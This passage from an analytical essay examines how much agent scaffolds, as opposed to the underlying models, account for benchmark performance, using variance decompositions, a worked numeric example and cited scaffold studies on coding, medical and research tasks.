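| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56 | 82 | 84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69 | 86 | 75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76 | 82 | 78 |

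Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on the scaffold, but Opus had the largest gap on these questions. The two planning scaffolds look much better than ReAct for most models, but ReAct also had different tools, so the gains can't all be credited to planning.

The two planning scaffolds had the same tools, so the comparison between them is fairer. Opus and Sonnet each scored about the same in both. Gemini scored 11 points higher in the scaffold that plans once and then executes, while Haiku scored 26 points lower. A weak model may do worse with a fixed plan because it writes a bad one, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

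The failed prediction about questions with files is weaker evidence against planning than it seems. Gemini and GPT-5.5 already answered all the harder document questions correctly with ReAct, so planning could not improve their scores on those questions. The models also ran without extended reasoning, and a model that reasons at length before acting might gain less from a separate planning step. The planner is prompted to write a detailed list of steps, but not to compare different approaches, which choosing a research direction requires.

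The accuracies in the table also show that the shares depend heavily on which models and scaffolds are included. With all five models, the model's share is about three-quarters, and the scaffold and the pairing account for about an eighth each. Without Haiku, by far the weakest model, the model's share falls to 24% and the scaffold's rises to 54%. If ReAct is left out instead, the scaffold's share falls below 1%.

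Other controlled comparisons find substantial scaffold effects. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran five open-weight models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks. The scaffold and its pairing with the model together accounted for about a quarter of the variance, and no scaffold was best for every model and kind of task. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing only the scaffold moved GPT-4o's success rate on 15 customer-service tasks by 27 percentage points. That is a difference of only four tasks, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

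### Why a small share doesn't rule out hidden ability

A variance decomposition divides up the differences in scores among the scaffolds that researchers tested. If all of those scaffolds lack something important, the omission lowers every score, and therefore the average, but it isn't counted in the share of variance attributed to either the model or the scaffold.

Suppose someone adds a third scaffold to the earlier example, and the three models score 50, 70 and 90 in it:

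| Scaffold | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Second | 22 | 42 | 62 | 42 |
| Third | 50 | 70 | 90 | 70 |

The overall average is now 50.7. The squared model effects add up to 2,400 and the squared scaffold effects to 1,688, so the scaffold's share is 1,688/4,088, or about 41%. The models are the same as before. Even when the scaffold's share was 0.4%, each model could have scored about 30 points more in a better scaffold.

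Scaffolds can also change which tasks a model solves without changing its average score. If a model solves half of the tasks with one scaffold and the other half with another, the averages are identical and the scaffold's share is zero, even though the model can solve every task with one scaffold or the other.

*ReCreate* compared five scaffolds around GPT-4o. The best one solved 147 coding issues, and the five together solved 184. The five had only 52 solved issues in common, and the other four scaffolds each missed between 65 and 82 of the 184. To measure how much of this variation is luck, one could run the best scaffold five times and count how many different issues it solves. If the total came close to 184, the variety of scaffolds would have added little.

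One weakness of the sampling argument is that people can use it to dismiss any negative result, since the next scaffold might always be the one that helps. But developers have now tried many designs, including the 65 scaffold families in Bulut's data. If a simple change could add 30 points for every model, someone would probably have found it.

Results with newer coding models support this reply. According to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with a scaffold of about 100 lines and 77.6% with a far more elaborate one. The near-tie between greedy search and tree search on FML-bench also supports the reply.

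Automatically designed scaffolds have improved performance further, but not all of the gain is ability that earlier scaffolds hid. In *ReCreate*, Claude Opus 4.5 studied GPT-5 mini's successes and failures on a small set of tasks and rewrote its prompts, tools and memory. GPT-5 mini then averaged 66.2 across 13 sets of new tasks, compared with 60.1 with the best of three human-designed scaffolds. On the two sets of coding issues, the gain was less than two points. When GPT-5 mini rewrote its own scaffold, it failed to beat the human designs in most domains, so much of the improvement seems to have come from having a stronger model design the scaffold.

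The reply is strongest for coding, where tests tell developers quickly whether a new scaffold works. Developers have had much less chance to search for scaffolds that improve the choice of research directions, because judging the results takes experts and time. Even on tasks with automatic scores, there were still large gains to be found in 2026, such as those from fork-and-flush.

Few of these studies tested planning. Ríos-García and colleagues had no scaffold with a planning phase, and Bulut did not classify scaffolds by whether they had one. Two of Starace's three scaffolds had a planning phase, but Starace tested them on questions with known answers. Wang and colleagues also built a scaffold in which they can switch off planning without changing anything else, which is a much cleaner design, but its planning tool tracks finished and unfinished steps and doesn't make the model choose between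 approaches. The small shares attributed to scaffolds are therefore good evidence that switching among common coding scaffolds matters less than switching models, but weak evidence about whether a scaffold built for choosing research directions would help.
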